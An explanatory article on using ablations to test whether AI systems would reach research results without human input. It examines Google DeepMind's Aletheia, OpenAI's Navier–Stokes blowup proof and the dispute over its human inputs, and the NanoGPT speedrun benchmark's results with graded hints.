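# Removing human input to test whether an AI reproduces a research result on its own

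## What does it mean to test an AI's research without human help?

AI systems now produce research results, especially in mathematics, where experts or software can check a proof line by line. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released 722 papers addressing 372 open problems. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an essay on AI and mathematical discovery, treats that date as a dividing line for the field. People contribute to such work by choosing and wording the problem, building the software around the model, and often reading drafts, replying to them and deciding which one to publish. To test the AI without that help, researchers remove a specified part of it, rerun the system with everything else unchanged, and check whether it still reaches the result.

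### Ablation, from components to people

Machine-learning researchers call this kind of test an ablation. They remove one part of a system or procedure and rerun the rest to see what that part contributed. Engineers know how they built each component but often don't know how much it adds to the whole system. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, used the word "ablation" in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. He borrowed it from biology, where it means removing part of an organism.

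Suppose a spam filter looks at the words of an email and the sender's address, and catches 95 of every 100 spam messages. If its builders delete the part that reads addresses and it still catches 94, the address was adding very little. If it catches only 60, the address was contributing a lot. The comparison is valid only if nothing else changed.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom built an agent (a language model working in a loop with tools) to work on open conjectures. The agent can hand work to subagents and search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. In an earlier benchmark on a different set of conjectures, neither feature improved accuracy over a basic agent with minimal tools. Adamczewski and Bloom kept both because future models may make better use of them. An ablation result may not hold for a different model or different tasks.

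Human input here means anything people add to a particular research effort. An aided run includes the input under study, while an unaided run has stated human inputs removed. Comparing these runs shows what the input contributed, and the same procedure works on people. Because the same system can succeed on one run and fail on the next, the comparison should use the success rate per run, which is the probability that a run reaches the result under fixed conditions and a fixed budget. If that rate is $p_1$ with the input and $p_0$ without it, the input contributed $p_1 - p_0$. One published success with the input shows that $p_1$ is greater than zero, but doesn't give an estimate of $p_0$.

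More human input can make an AI's research results worse. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes an automated research system with seven settings for human involvement, from full autonomy to approval of every step. Targeted input at a few important decisions worked better than either full autonomy or step-by-step oversight.

One input can also substitute for another. Suppose a hint names the right technique, and a reviewer of the drafts would have steered the system to that technique anyway. The system still succeeds if either the hint or the reviewer is removed, but fails if both are. Some input always remains, because someone has to give the model a problem. "Without human help" therefore means "without these particular inputs", and a test means little unless its designers say which inputs they removed.

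### Correctness, credit and the counterfactual

People arguing about AI discoveries tend to treat three questions as one: whether the result is correct, who did which part, and whether the AI would have reached it without human help.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread, shows the difference between asking whether a result is correct, who deserves credit for it, and whether an AI would have found it alone. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had found the proof working with Claude, Anthropic's model. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checkers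 a day later. According to Alpöge's own account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Neither the proof-checkers nor the account can establish whether Claude would have found the proof without Alpöge. The direct way to find out is to run the AI without that help.

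An AI can deserve credit for a result that it would not have reached without human help. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the share of the Riemann zeta function's zeros proven to obey the Riemann hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Jarred Sumner, who prompted Claude, is not a mathematician. He asked for a real attempt at the full hypothesis, and Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. Sumner told it to try again, and then mostly sent messages such as "keep going" while about 60 subagents worked for a day and a half. The mathematics would normally be credited to Claude, but the run might well have ended after the 650 failed ideas if nobody had typed anything, and Anthropic thinks the encouragement helped. A short script could have sent the same messages, so there are two different ablations to run: one with no encouragement, and one with automatic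 encouragement and no person.

Participants' own guesses are weak evidence too. The mathematician Ravi Vakil and his colleagues got the idea for a general proof from a Gemini-based system's proof of a simpler case. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, Vakil first says he would have found the proof given enough time, then adds, "I think so. I'm not sure. I don't know." He was guessing what the mathematicians would have managed without the AI, and there is no reason to expect better guesses about what the AI would have managed without them.

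### What people put in, from start to finish

Two efforts supply most of the examples here. One is Aletheia, a mathematics agent from Google DeepMind that Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, describe in detail. The other is OpenAI's entry to First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems whose contributors had solved them but not published the solutions. Roughly in order of time, the inputs are these:

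1. Choice of problem. Aletheia's successes were rare, and Feng and colleagues suggest that a feel for what such a system can do may matter for finding them. Someone who picks well has already contributed.
2. Framing, meaning how people word, narrow or split the problem before the system starts. When Aletheia worked through 700 open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, 63 of its answers were technically correct, but 50 of those solved a reading of the question that Erdős had not intended. Tighter wording might have prevented some of that.
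3. Hints, meaning information about the solution that the system gets before or during a run. In OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) the company says it sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts. Vakil's team went further and sketched the general proof for the model to fill in.
4. The scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, search, checking or other agents. Aletheia's has one subagent to write solutions, one to verify them and one to revise them.
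5. Intermediate feedback, a reply to partial work during a run, from a person or an automatic checker. Ernest Ryu, an optimisation theorist, settled a 42-year-old question with ChatGPT by checking its faulty proofs, keeping the correct parts and pasting them into a new prompt.
6. Selection among outputs. For some First Proof problems OpenAI presented the best of a few attempts, and people judged which was best.
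7. Checking the finished result.

A person can check an AI's finished work without helping it, provided nobody uses the verdict to change or choose the result. Telling the system that step four is wrong turns the check into intermediate feedback, and using the check to pick which draft to release turns it into selection.

### When has a rerun reached "the same result"?

An unaided run will hardly ever end in the same text as the original, so its designers have to decide what counts.

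Testers can ask for the same theorem or the same measured gain. Software can check whether the theorem is the same. Adamczewski and Bloom, for example, accept a proof only if a program called Comparator confirms that it proves exactly the formal statement they set. A measured gain needs a threshold, because people could reasonably disagree about whether an unaided Claude would have reproduced the discovery if it had raised the 41.6% bound to 60% instead of 67.2%. The threshold has to be set before the run, because people will argue less honestly about it once they have seen the result.

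It makes sense to require the same method when the removed input was a hint about method. Suppose a person had suggested combining two techniques, and the AI proves the theorem another way without that suggestion. The AI evidently did not need the hint to prove the theorem, but we still do not know whether it would have thought of the combination itself.

When the test is meant to judge an AI's ability, a different solution that is as good as the original should be enough. Aletheia's solution to the seventh First Proof problem differed so much from the human one that Feng and colleagues considered it worth a separate paper, and it would be unreasonable to count it as a failed reproduction.

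The number of successes can depend heavily on what counts as reproducing a result. Feng and colleagues took the prompts behind five research papers to which Aletheia had contributed and gave them to Gemini Deep Think, an agent using the same base model without Aletheia's scaffold. They count three successes. In one, Deep Think proved a weaker bound than Aletheia had, which they judged satisfactory. In another, the original exchange was too messy to replay exactly, and they write that Deep Think "essentially succeeded". Requiring an equally sharp bound and a faithful replay would leave one clear success out of five.

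### Why announcements do not settle it

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) is the written version of the mathematician Terence Tao's public lecture at that July's International Congress of Mathematicians. In it, he remarks that most of the evidence on AI's mathematical ability did not come from controlled conditions. The lecture is about the goals of mathematics, so he mentions four shortcomings of this evidence only in passing. Adamczewski and Bloom later put them in a numbered list and add a fifth, that nobody systematically compares different models on the same problems.

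The first concern is reporting bias, since companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures. When OpenAI published ten new results on 1 August 2026, Willison (2026) noted that there was no news of how many other problems the company had paid to attempt without solving them. The Erdős project gave a full count. Aletheia attempted 700 problems and returned 212 candidate answers. Thirteen correctly addressed the intended question, and four of those were the first known solutions to all or part of the problem. A reader who heard only about the four would have greatly overestimated Aletheia's success rate.

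Another gap is undisclosed cost, and even a disclosed figure can be ambiguous. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes the company as saying that the tokens needed for the August solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison took this to mean less than $2,000 for each problem, but it could also mean the total for all ten.

Another problem is unclear human guidance. Tao calls such guidance "human scaffolding", meaning help from people rather than the software that "scaffold" usually refers to. The problem predates the current wave of results. In 2025 Gregor Dolinar, president of the International Mathematical Olympiad, said in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* that his organisation could not validate how much computing the AI entrants had used, whether people had been involved, or whether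 the results were reproducible. The quarrel over OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026 is also partly about human guidance. OpenAI was unusually open about its First Proof entry and conceded that the process fell short of a properly controlled evaluation. Still, even a complete list of inputs would have shown only what people did.

Tao's remaining worry is contamination, the overlap between a problem and earlier literature. Nine of Aletheia's thirteen good answers were to problems whose solutions were already in print. One of those problems, which Erdős posed in 1980, was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 selection test for China's Olympiad team. Contamination is a more serious problem for an ablation than for a claim of novelty, because a system that has memorized the answer passes the unaided test without deriving it. Leakage is the general term for any way a system gets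 all or part of an answer other than by deriving it.

Tao mentions First Proof as an exception to this. For its second batch of ten problems, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves, and expert referees passed at least one solution on seven of the problems, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars each. FrontierMath Erdős goes further, with open problems, a fixed budget and no human guidance during the run. Both are good measurements of what AI systems do once experts have given them a well-posed problem. But neither test includes runs with human help for comparison, so they don't measure how much a hint or a reviewer would have added.

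### Labelling autonomy and testing it

To make announcements less vague, Feng and colleagues propose grading every AI-assisted result on two axes, a system modelled on the official levels for self-driving cars. The first axis rates mathematical significance from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (a landmark breakthrough). The second rates autonomy. At Level H, "primarily human", people produced the core mathematics and the AI's part was minor. At Level C, a collaboration, both sides contributed something essential. At Level A, "essentially autonomous", the AI generated the core content "without any essential human intervention". Feng and colleagues also suggest publishing a human-AI interaction card, a short table of who asked what and who answered, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs.

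These grades are a sensible record of what happened, but the paper's examples show fairly clearly that they don't measure how much the AI depended on people. In one Level C project, Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas, and two mathematicians worked out the details and devised simpler proofs. The project would be graded C whether or not Aletheia could have finished the work alone. The thirteen Erdős solutions are graded Level A because people corrected only minor inaccuracies in them, but the grade doesn't reflect the work of the team of mathematicians who found them among 212 candidates. Level H even covers cases where talking to an AI led people to the key idea and the research "may not have happened without AI assistance".

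The word "essential" makes the definition of Level A hard to apply. Calling an intervention inessential means predicting that the run would have succeeded without it, and a grader who has seen only one run is guessing. The interaction cards are more useful here than the grades because they show a tester which human inputs to remove. In the card for Aletheia's most autonomous paper, a calculation of certain constants in arithmetic geometry, a person asks about three families of cases one after another, and the system answers correctly each time. An ablation would ask about all three in a single question.

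Few projects have deliberately varied the help an AI gets while keeping the task the same. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) did so with 60 research tasks and 18 combinations of model and agent software. The average score fell from 50.91 with a full description of the method to 29.10 with only the method's name and 26.62 with neither.

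## Which human inputs lay behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof?

Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof of September 2026. But OpenAI described its procedure in enough detail to list most of the human inputs and work out which reruns would separate their effects. The list is also relevant to a dispute, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI's first description of the effort left out most of these inputs.

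The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. OpenAI proved that, under these equations, a smooth outside force can make a fluid that starts at rest reach unlimited speed in a finite time, while its total energy stays finite.

Much of the dispute is about the outside force. In OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (2026), the main equation is

$$\partial_t u + (u\cdot\nabla)u - \nu\Delta u + \nabla p = f,$$

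where $u$ is the fluid's velocity, $p$ its pressure, $\nu$ its viscosity and $f$ the outside force. Someone looking for a "blowup", a flow whose speed becomes infinite, can pick any incompressible flow and pressure and define $f$ as whatever the left-hand side comes to. The equation then holds automatically. The difficulty is that individual terms on the left grow without limit as the flow blows up, and they have to cancel so precisely that $f$ stays smooth. OpenAI's flow is a vortex that narrows faster than it shortens. Small oscillating pulses around it cancel the part of the force that would otherwise become infinite.

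The official Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million Millennium Prize Problems, has four versions. Settling A or B requires proving that a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, in infinite space or in a space that repeats periodically. Settling C or D requires finding a flow that breaks down in one of those two settings, and the flow may be driven by a smooth outside force. OpenAI proved C and D. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett calls this route to the prize "a controversial loophole".

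### The inputs OpenAI described

OpenAI gave its account on 8 September in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). It contains eight inputs:

1. A rumour. On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard that two Millennium Prize problems had fallen. They had also been training a new model since 28 August, and it was doing unusually well on benchmarks. They set it to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others.
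2. A division of the question. Staff gave versions A and B to some groups of agents, and versions C and D to others. Covering all four gave away nothing about which was true, but it guaranteed that some groups would look only for a breakdown.
3. "Easier" problems. One was whether the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity, can blow up. Nearly 100 agents found a blowup with no outside force in about 50 hours.
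4. The Euler solution as a prompt. Staff gave it to agents that they were now assigning to Navier–Stokes. This was a hint, even though AI agents had produced its contents.
5. More agents. Once staff had seen the Euler solution, they judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem and moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems.
6. Merged insights. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and wrote follow-up prompts from them. The group that found the proof received this kind of guidance.
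7. A newer model. When a further-trained version became available during the effort, OpenAI switched the agents to it.
8. Tools. The agents could run code and read a cached copy of the internet, so they could look up published research.

The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They reached the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check a version in Lean. The agents produced about 130 billion output tokens (the small pieces of text a model generates) while solving Navier–Stokes, out of about 300 billion across all the problems they attempted. Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices, which puts the Navier–Stokes share at about $6.5 million. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that OpenAI's representatives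 also said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that they put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars".

If the Euler agents started at the same time as the others, they finished on 3 or 4 September. The Navier–Stokes agents would then have had the Euler solution for less than 40 hours, so the decisive work may well have come after people intervened.

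OpenAI mentions no mathematical idea that came from a person, and it says the follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. But its staff decided which results to pass on and when, and a PhD supervisor who did the same for a student would expect some credit. The list of eight inputs above may also be incomplete. The European Mathematical Society (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together, but the list includes little work for a mathematician.

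A tester would want the actual prompts, and OpenAI says it offered to show all of them to Buckmaster and his collaborator, Levent Alpöge. On 3 September, while the agents were still running, Terence Tao had warned of a less open scenario. According to the summary in eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), a company in that scenario solves Navier–Stokes with enormous computing power and keeps the whole process out of public view.

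### Buckmaster's account

Buckmaster, of New York University, and Alpöge, of Anthropic, had worked together for about a year on closely related equations. They used several AI models, including Claude and the models in Codex. On 15 August they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. They published on 7 September, the day before OpenAI did.

On 6 September Buckmaster spoke to OpenAI by phone. He says OpenAI showed him a prompt and told him that its staff had given the model only the problem statement. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, had told Alpöge there was "very little human input". Buckmaster says OpenAI's account changed during the call as colleagues sent Bubeck corrections. In the corrected account, a whole team had worked on the problem and had begun with the unforced version. The team had first given the model easier problems,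 including Euler, and somebody had used Codex to write the prompt Buckmaster had seen.

Live Science reports that Bubeck called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory", but Buckmaster's version of the corrected story and OpenAI's published account largely agree on the human inputs. Word count is a bad measure of what an input contributes. "Very little human input" might be true by that measure, since telling thousands of agents to drop one problem and start on another takes very few words. Early press coverage simplified the story further. Scientific American reported Buckmaster as alleging that OpenAI had finished the work with a single prompt.

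Buckmaster also argues that a model with only the problem statement would not arrive at the forced route in a few days. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, had opened that route, and Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else working on it. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they build an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved flow, and combine them into a flow that blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force can be rough. By 2023 they had a blowup for a version of the Euler equations with a rough force. Somebody still had to make the force smooth to meet the prize conditions for Navier–Stokes.

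This argument is weaker than it looks. The agents needed no insight to think of using a force, because versions C and D allow one and OpenAI had assigned those versions to some groups. The Córdoba–Martínez-Zoroa method is much less obvious, but it was in print and the agents could read the literature. After Buckmaster and Alpöge published, Tao wrote in a blog post, *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, that experts now widely expected a blowup with smooth forcing to be possible. So the agents could have reached the method without any private information. Still, most specialists had read the same papers and chosen other methods, and it would be useful to know what led the agents to choose differently.

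It is also unclear how similar the two teams' proofs are. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the approaches appeared to be different. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Bubeck said OpenAI had solved Euler by totally different means from the pair's, but the magazine reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs. Quanta Magazine found that both teams had relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI named neither of them in the section on previous work in its paper of 8 September. Two days later the European Mathematical Society pointed to their work among the paper's references, so OpenAI seems to have added it in between. A citation added later is poor evidence of what the agents read, and a log of the pages they opened would be much better.

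### Could the Codex sessions have leaked?

Buckmaster says he and Alpöge put all their drafts into Codex throughout the project. If OpenAI trained its new model on those drafts, part of the method could have reached the agents without anyone at OpenAI intending it.

In its account of 8 September, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before publication. It added that it could not rule out, "while unlikely", that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. The next evening it went further, saying in a statement to the New York Times that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could have affected the system, through training or otherwise. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes the statement, which appears to be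 OpenAI's most recent on the question.

Those two months include August, when the pair made their breakthrough on Euler, so the statement covers the drafts that would have helped OpenAI most. It does not cover earlier work on the project, and it mentions only Buckmaster's prompts, although Alpöge used the same tools. OpenAI's usual rules don't resolve the question either, because they depend on the type of account, and Live Science could not establish which type Buckmaster had. Axios reports that by default the company does not train on enterprise customers' data, but personal ChatGPT users have to opt out.

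*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that no evidence proves the pair's private work trained the model. If OpenAI's later statement is right, it rules out leakage of the August drafts and leaves only a fairly remote possibility. But outsiders have only the company's word for it, and Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation.

### Knowing that a problem can be solved

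Altman explained the decision to start: "We were curious if ours could do it too." By OpenAI's account, the rumour contained no mathematics, but it was still a human input, because believing a problem is solvable affects how long people keep trying.

Suppose a team thinks there is a 10% chance that its system can solve a certain problem, and that if it can, each day of running has a 50% chance of producing the solution. After two days without success, the team should put the chance that the system can solve the problem at under 3%, and it would probably stop. If the team had instead started at 90% because it had heard that somebody else's AI solved the problem, it should still put the chance at 69% after those two days, and it would probably run the system for a third day.

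The rumour had this effect even though it was false. Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved a forced version of Euler, which is not a Millennium problem. Live Science quotes Tao as saying of the episode that even a rumour of someone working on a massive problem can now trigger a massive AI effort.

OpenAI says it began with all the open Millennium problems, which suggests that on 1 September it did not know which two had supposedly been solved. By 6 September it believed, from the rumour, that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes. It doesn't say when it came to believe this. The date matters because OpenAI moved its agents to Navier–Stokes in between, probably on 3 or 4 September, and the rumour would have been more useful if it had identified the problem by then. Buckmaster says that on 3 September he emailed a mathematician at OpenAI to say that the rumour was probably about him. He described neither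 the problem nor the method, but he is a specialist in these equations, and OpenAI's own proof cites his earlier work on them, so his name alone would have suggested a problem about fluids. OpenAI says it switched because of the Euler solution, which would be a sufficient reason, and there is no evidence that the email influenced the decision.

OpenAI doesn't say whether it told the agents in its prompts that somebody was thought to have solved the problem. If it did, the agents may have been slower to give up on difficult approaches.

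### Six reruns that would separate the inputs

A useful set of reruns would change one human input at a time, except in runs meant to remove them all. Every run would use the same model version, copy of the internet and budget, perhaps the original 130 billion tokens, and would count as successful if it produced a Lean-checked proof of version C or D. Each condition would need several runs, which soon becomes expensive.

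The proof has been public since 8 September, so a model trained on later text may reproduce it from its training data. The version without an outside force can't serve as a new test either, because Buckmaster and Alpöge, again with a lot of help from AI, proved in November that the equations can blow up in that case too. Their proof closed what Shaw (2026), in *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof*, also calls a loophole. A clean rerun now needs the model versions OpenAI used in September, assuming it kept them, and a copy of the internet from before 7 September. Only OpenAI could do this, since the model was internal.

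The simplest rerun would give the agents only the official statement, with all four versions, and the usual tools. Buckmaster says this is the situation OpenAI first described to him. If the agents still succeeded about as often, the other inputs were unnecessary. If they failed every time, at least one of the removed inputs probably mattered, but the testers would not know which.

The same setup offers a quicker way to test Buckmaster's argument about the forced route, because testers don't have to wait for a finished proof. They could start a few hundred small runs, stop each after a few hours, and count how many were trying a smooth force and how many of those had turned to the layered method. If hardly any had, it would be harder to believe that the agents found the route from the statement alone, and the effect of the other inputs would need explaining. If many had, the "red flag" would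 look like an ordinary choice. The official statement mentions a force, but a short version limited to whether smooth flows can break down does not, so it would be worth running both.

A rerun could let every group see all four versions of the question and choose among them, with everything else unchanged. This would show how much OpenAI gained by making some groups look only for a breakdown. The gain was probably small. In *Finite-time blowup*, a Quomodocumque blog post from the night that Buckmaster and Alpöge published, the author recalls hearing many specialists say over the years that a counterexample was the right way to bet. A model trained on those specialists' writing would probably favor a counterexample too.

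Removing the Euler solution is more interesting because it may have helped in two ways. It may have supplied a method, since small oscillations grow on top of a smooth background flow in both of OpenAI's proofs. Or it may have persuaded everyone that Navier–Stokes was within reach. To distinguish these effects, OpenAI could give agents the full Euler proof in some runs, only the sentence "the Euler equations can blow up" in others, and nothing in the rest, with the same number of agents working on Navier–Stokes from the start. If the sentence helped as much as the proof, the benefit came from knowing that a blowup was possible. Agents should be free to try Euler first if they decide to on their own, because choosing a good intermediate problem is part of the ability being tested.

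Without merging, each group would work alone until the end. If the success rate per run fell, the next test would have a script run Codex on the groups' notes every few hours, with no person deciding when to run it or what to pass on. If that restored the success rate, the scaffold could do the merging without human input. OpenAI would have to use one model version throughout. In the original effort, it changed the model and merged the groups' ideas within the same few days, so either could have caused any improvement.

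Leakage through Codex is much harder to test with a rerun. Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked on the project for about a year, so a model that could not have trained on any of their sessions would need a knowledge cutoff (the date after which nothing entered its training data) some time in 2025. Such a model would be far weaker than the September model. If it found the proof, that would show an AI could do so without the drafts, but it would be much more likely to fail, which would show almost nothing. Training the September model again without the pair's data would be a fairer test, but might well cost more than the proof did. It would be more practical for an outside auditor to search the training data for the sessions. The proof's publication doesn't affect such an audit, but the auditor might miss data that OpenAI had de-identified or processed into another form.

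The rumour is the only input that can no longer be cleanly removed, because OpenAI's staff can't remake their decision of the morning of 1 September without having heard it. OpenAI could still test part of its effect by giving the September model the full 300 billion tokens and a list of the problems that were open at the end of August, and letting it decide how to divide the tokens among them. If the model regularly allocated enough tokens to Navier–Stokes to solve it, the system did not need people to choose the problem.

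Testers could study the more general effect of believing that a problem is solvable without using Navier–Stokes. They could take problems that have been solved but whose solutions are still unpublished, tell the agents in half of the runs that somebody recently solved the problem, and tell the other half nothing. They could compare the success rates and how long the agents kept going. They could also make the same announcement, falsely, about some unsolved problems to measure how much work a mistaken rumour wastes. Anyone with access to a good public model and a supply of such problems could run this experiment now.

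## What happens when hints and problem framing are taken away?

Rerunning OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort would cost millions of dollars, so most of what researchers know about removing hints comes from much smaller tasks. Researchers usually have the system attempt the same task with a full description of the solution, a partial one, and none. Comparing the first and last runs shows whether the hint mattered, and the partial runs show how much of it the system needed.

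In ASI-Bench, the graded test described earlier, agents gained very little from knowing only the method's name. Tests that vary the amount of help go back at least to SciCode, a 2024 collection of programming problems from scientific research. Testers could present each problem with or without a passage explaining the science behind it.

### Reproducing 19 speed records

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) describes a much more detailed graded test. The team, from Meta and the University of Edinburgh, took its tasks from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 as quickly as possible. Entrants all use the same hardware, a machine with eight H100 chips, and train the model until its validation loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls to 3.28. By May 2025 they had set 21 successive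 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to under three, and the code for every record was public.

In each task, an agent starts with the code for one record and tries to match the speed of the next. Zhao and colleagues left out one of the 20 possible tasks because its speedup came purely from a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the code uses.

Each task had hints in three formats: pseudocode (a sketch of the code change in simplified notation), a plain-language description, and a "mini-paper" that presents the change as a short research article. The model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the hints, and people checked and corrected them. An agent received no hint, one of the three, the pseudocode with the description, or all three. The team tested four models with five search methods, the part of the scaffold that decides which draft an agent works on next. They repeated everything with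 three random seeds, for a total of 6,840 runs of about ten hours each.

The benchmark measures success as the fraction of speedup recovered, or FSR:

$$\text{FSR}_i = \frac{t_i - t'_{i+1}}{t_i - t_{i+1}},$$

where $t_i$ is the training time of the record the agent starts from, $t_{i+1}$ is the time of the next human record, and $t'_{i+1}$ is the time the agent achieves. Suppose the starting record takes 300 seconds, the next human record takes 240, and the agent gets down to 288. The agent has saved 12 of the 60 seconds that people saved, so its FSR is 12/60, or 0.2. A score of 1 matches the human record, 0 means no improvement, and code that runs slower than the starting record scores below zero.

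The overall score is the average over the 19 tasks, so agents with very different results can have the same score. One agent could average 0.4 by recovering 40% of the speedup on every task, and another by matching the record on about 40% of tasks and recovering none of the speedup on the rest. If success means matching the record, the first agent's success rate per run would be zero and the second's would be about 40%.

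Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. The table shows the agents' results with hints, in percent. Each range covers the five search methods.

| Hints given | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode | 40–43 | 7–20 | 13–23 | 5–18 |
| Description | 16–26 | 6–10 | 9–19 | 3–14 |
| Mini-paper | 12–25 | 9–20 | 15–24 | 6–34 |
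| Pseudocode and description | 27–38 | 20–28 | 12–24 | 9–30 |
| All three | 24–46 | 24–41 | 14–26 | 10–31 |

OpenAI's o3-mini did best. Given only pseudocode, it scored at least 40% with every search method. Its top score, 46%, came with all three hints and one of the five search methods. With the other four, it scored lower with all three hints than with pseudocode alone.

The most useful hint format also depended on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually gained more from the mini-paper than from either other hint, while o3-mini usually gained the least from it. A tester who tried only one format could easily have misjudged how much either model gained from being told the answer.

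Gemini 2.5 Pro scored barely higher with hints than agents did without them. Even with all three descriptions of the change, it recovered about a quarter of the speedup at most. Removing the hints made little difference because Gemini could hardly use them, so the small gap isn't evidence that it could work without human help.

### How less help can produce a better score

DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Zhao and colleagues suggest that R1 tried to make the complicated changes described in the hint and produced buggy code. Without a hint, it often left the code almost unchanged.

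A hint can lower the average score even when it makes full success more likely. For example, an agent without a hint might always make a small adjustment that recovers 15% of the speedup. With the hint, it might attempt the full change, which recovers the whole speedup in 10% of runs and nothing in the rest. Its average FSR would fall from 0.15 to 0.10, even though it would now sometimes match the human record, which it never did without the hint. The rate of full success is more relevant than the average for testing whether an AI could have made a discovery alone.

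Extra documentation didn't help either. One of the records used FlexAttention, a PyTorch module for writing fast versions of the model's attention mechanism. It came out in August 2024, possibly too late to be in the training data for R1 or o3-mini, so Zhao and colleagues gave both models material from a blog post that explained the module with examples. On that record o3-mini's score fell from 0.10 to 0.06 and R1's from 0.09 to 0.07. These are small drops on a single task, but they make it unlikely that missing documentation was the main obstacle. The team suspects that o3-mini performs badly with long prompts, which would also explain why its score fell when prose was added to the pseudocode.

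Every agent in these tests was also given the human-written code for the previous record. Zhao and colleagues removed this input in a separate experiment with o3-mini. The agent kept all three hints but had to build each new record on its own earlier code. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, about 20% of the second (compared with about 60% when it started from the human code), and none of the third. The hints described changes to the human code, so they were of little use once the agent's own code had diverged from it.

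### Newer agents on the same contest

Those four models date from 2025, and the best recent agents are far stronger. The newer evidence comes from the live contest instead of the 19 tasks.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the 77 records that entrants set between May 2024 and March 2026. Four credit an AI agent alongside a person. *Aster* (2026) describes one agent that cut the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight rounds, mainly by improving how the program loads data from memory. Another agent, Station, found that one of the settings had no effect in the compiled code, a bug that people had missed for months. METR judges all four contributions to be fairly shallow, but no shallower than many recent human ones. It could not tell how closely people had directed the agents or how many attempts had failed, so the four records are weak evidence of what agents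 can do without help.

People still produce some of the biggest improvements. In October 2026, *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) cut the record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, a larger proportional gain than all the others since January 2025 combined. Brunborg used the machine's ordinary processors, which had been mostly idle during training, to build a table of which words tend to follow which. The small model uses this table as it trains.

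Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models and builds tools for AI research, has come closest to testing newer agents without hints. It used a separate track of the contest that counts training steps instead of seconds. Entrants can change the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's parameters during training) and a few related settings.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) covers about two weeks of work by two agents, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5, that could read other entrants' public submissions. The Claude agent reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record of 2,990. In one phase, the company required every idea to pass a check for novelty. Both agents proposed plenty of ideas, but none improved on the baseline. The agents' gains came from combining and tuning what other people had published.

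The agents also had a fair amount of help. Staff stepped in about 100 times, mostly to see what the agents were doing. One early message, which Prime Intellect says mattered a lot, explained that the goal was to keep improving on each new record, not just to get below 3,500 steps. The written instructions had included this from the start, but the agents had missed it. Staff also restarted the Claude agent once after it had stopped working. The agent then looked at the public submissions again and found a new technique, which became part of its record. Staff hadn't told it about the technique, but restarting it probably helped more than many hints would have.

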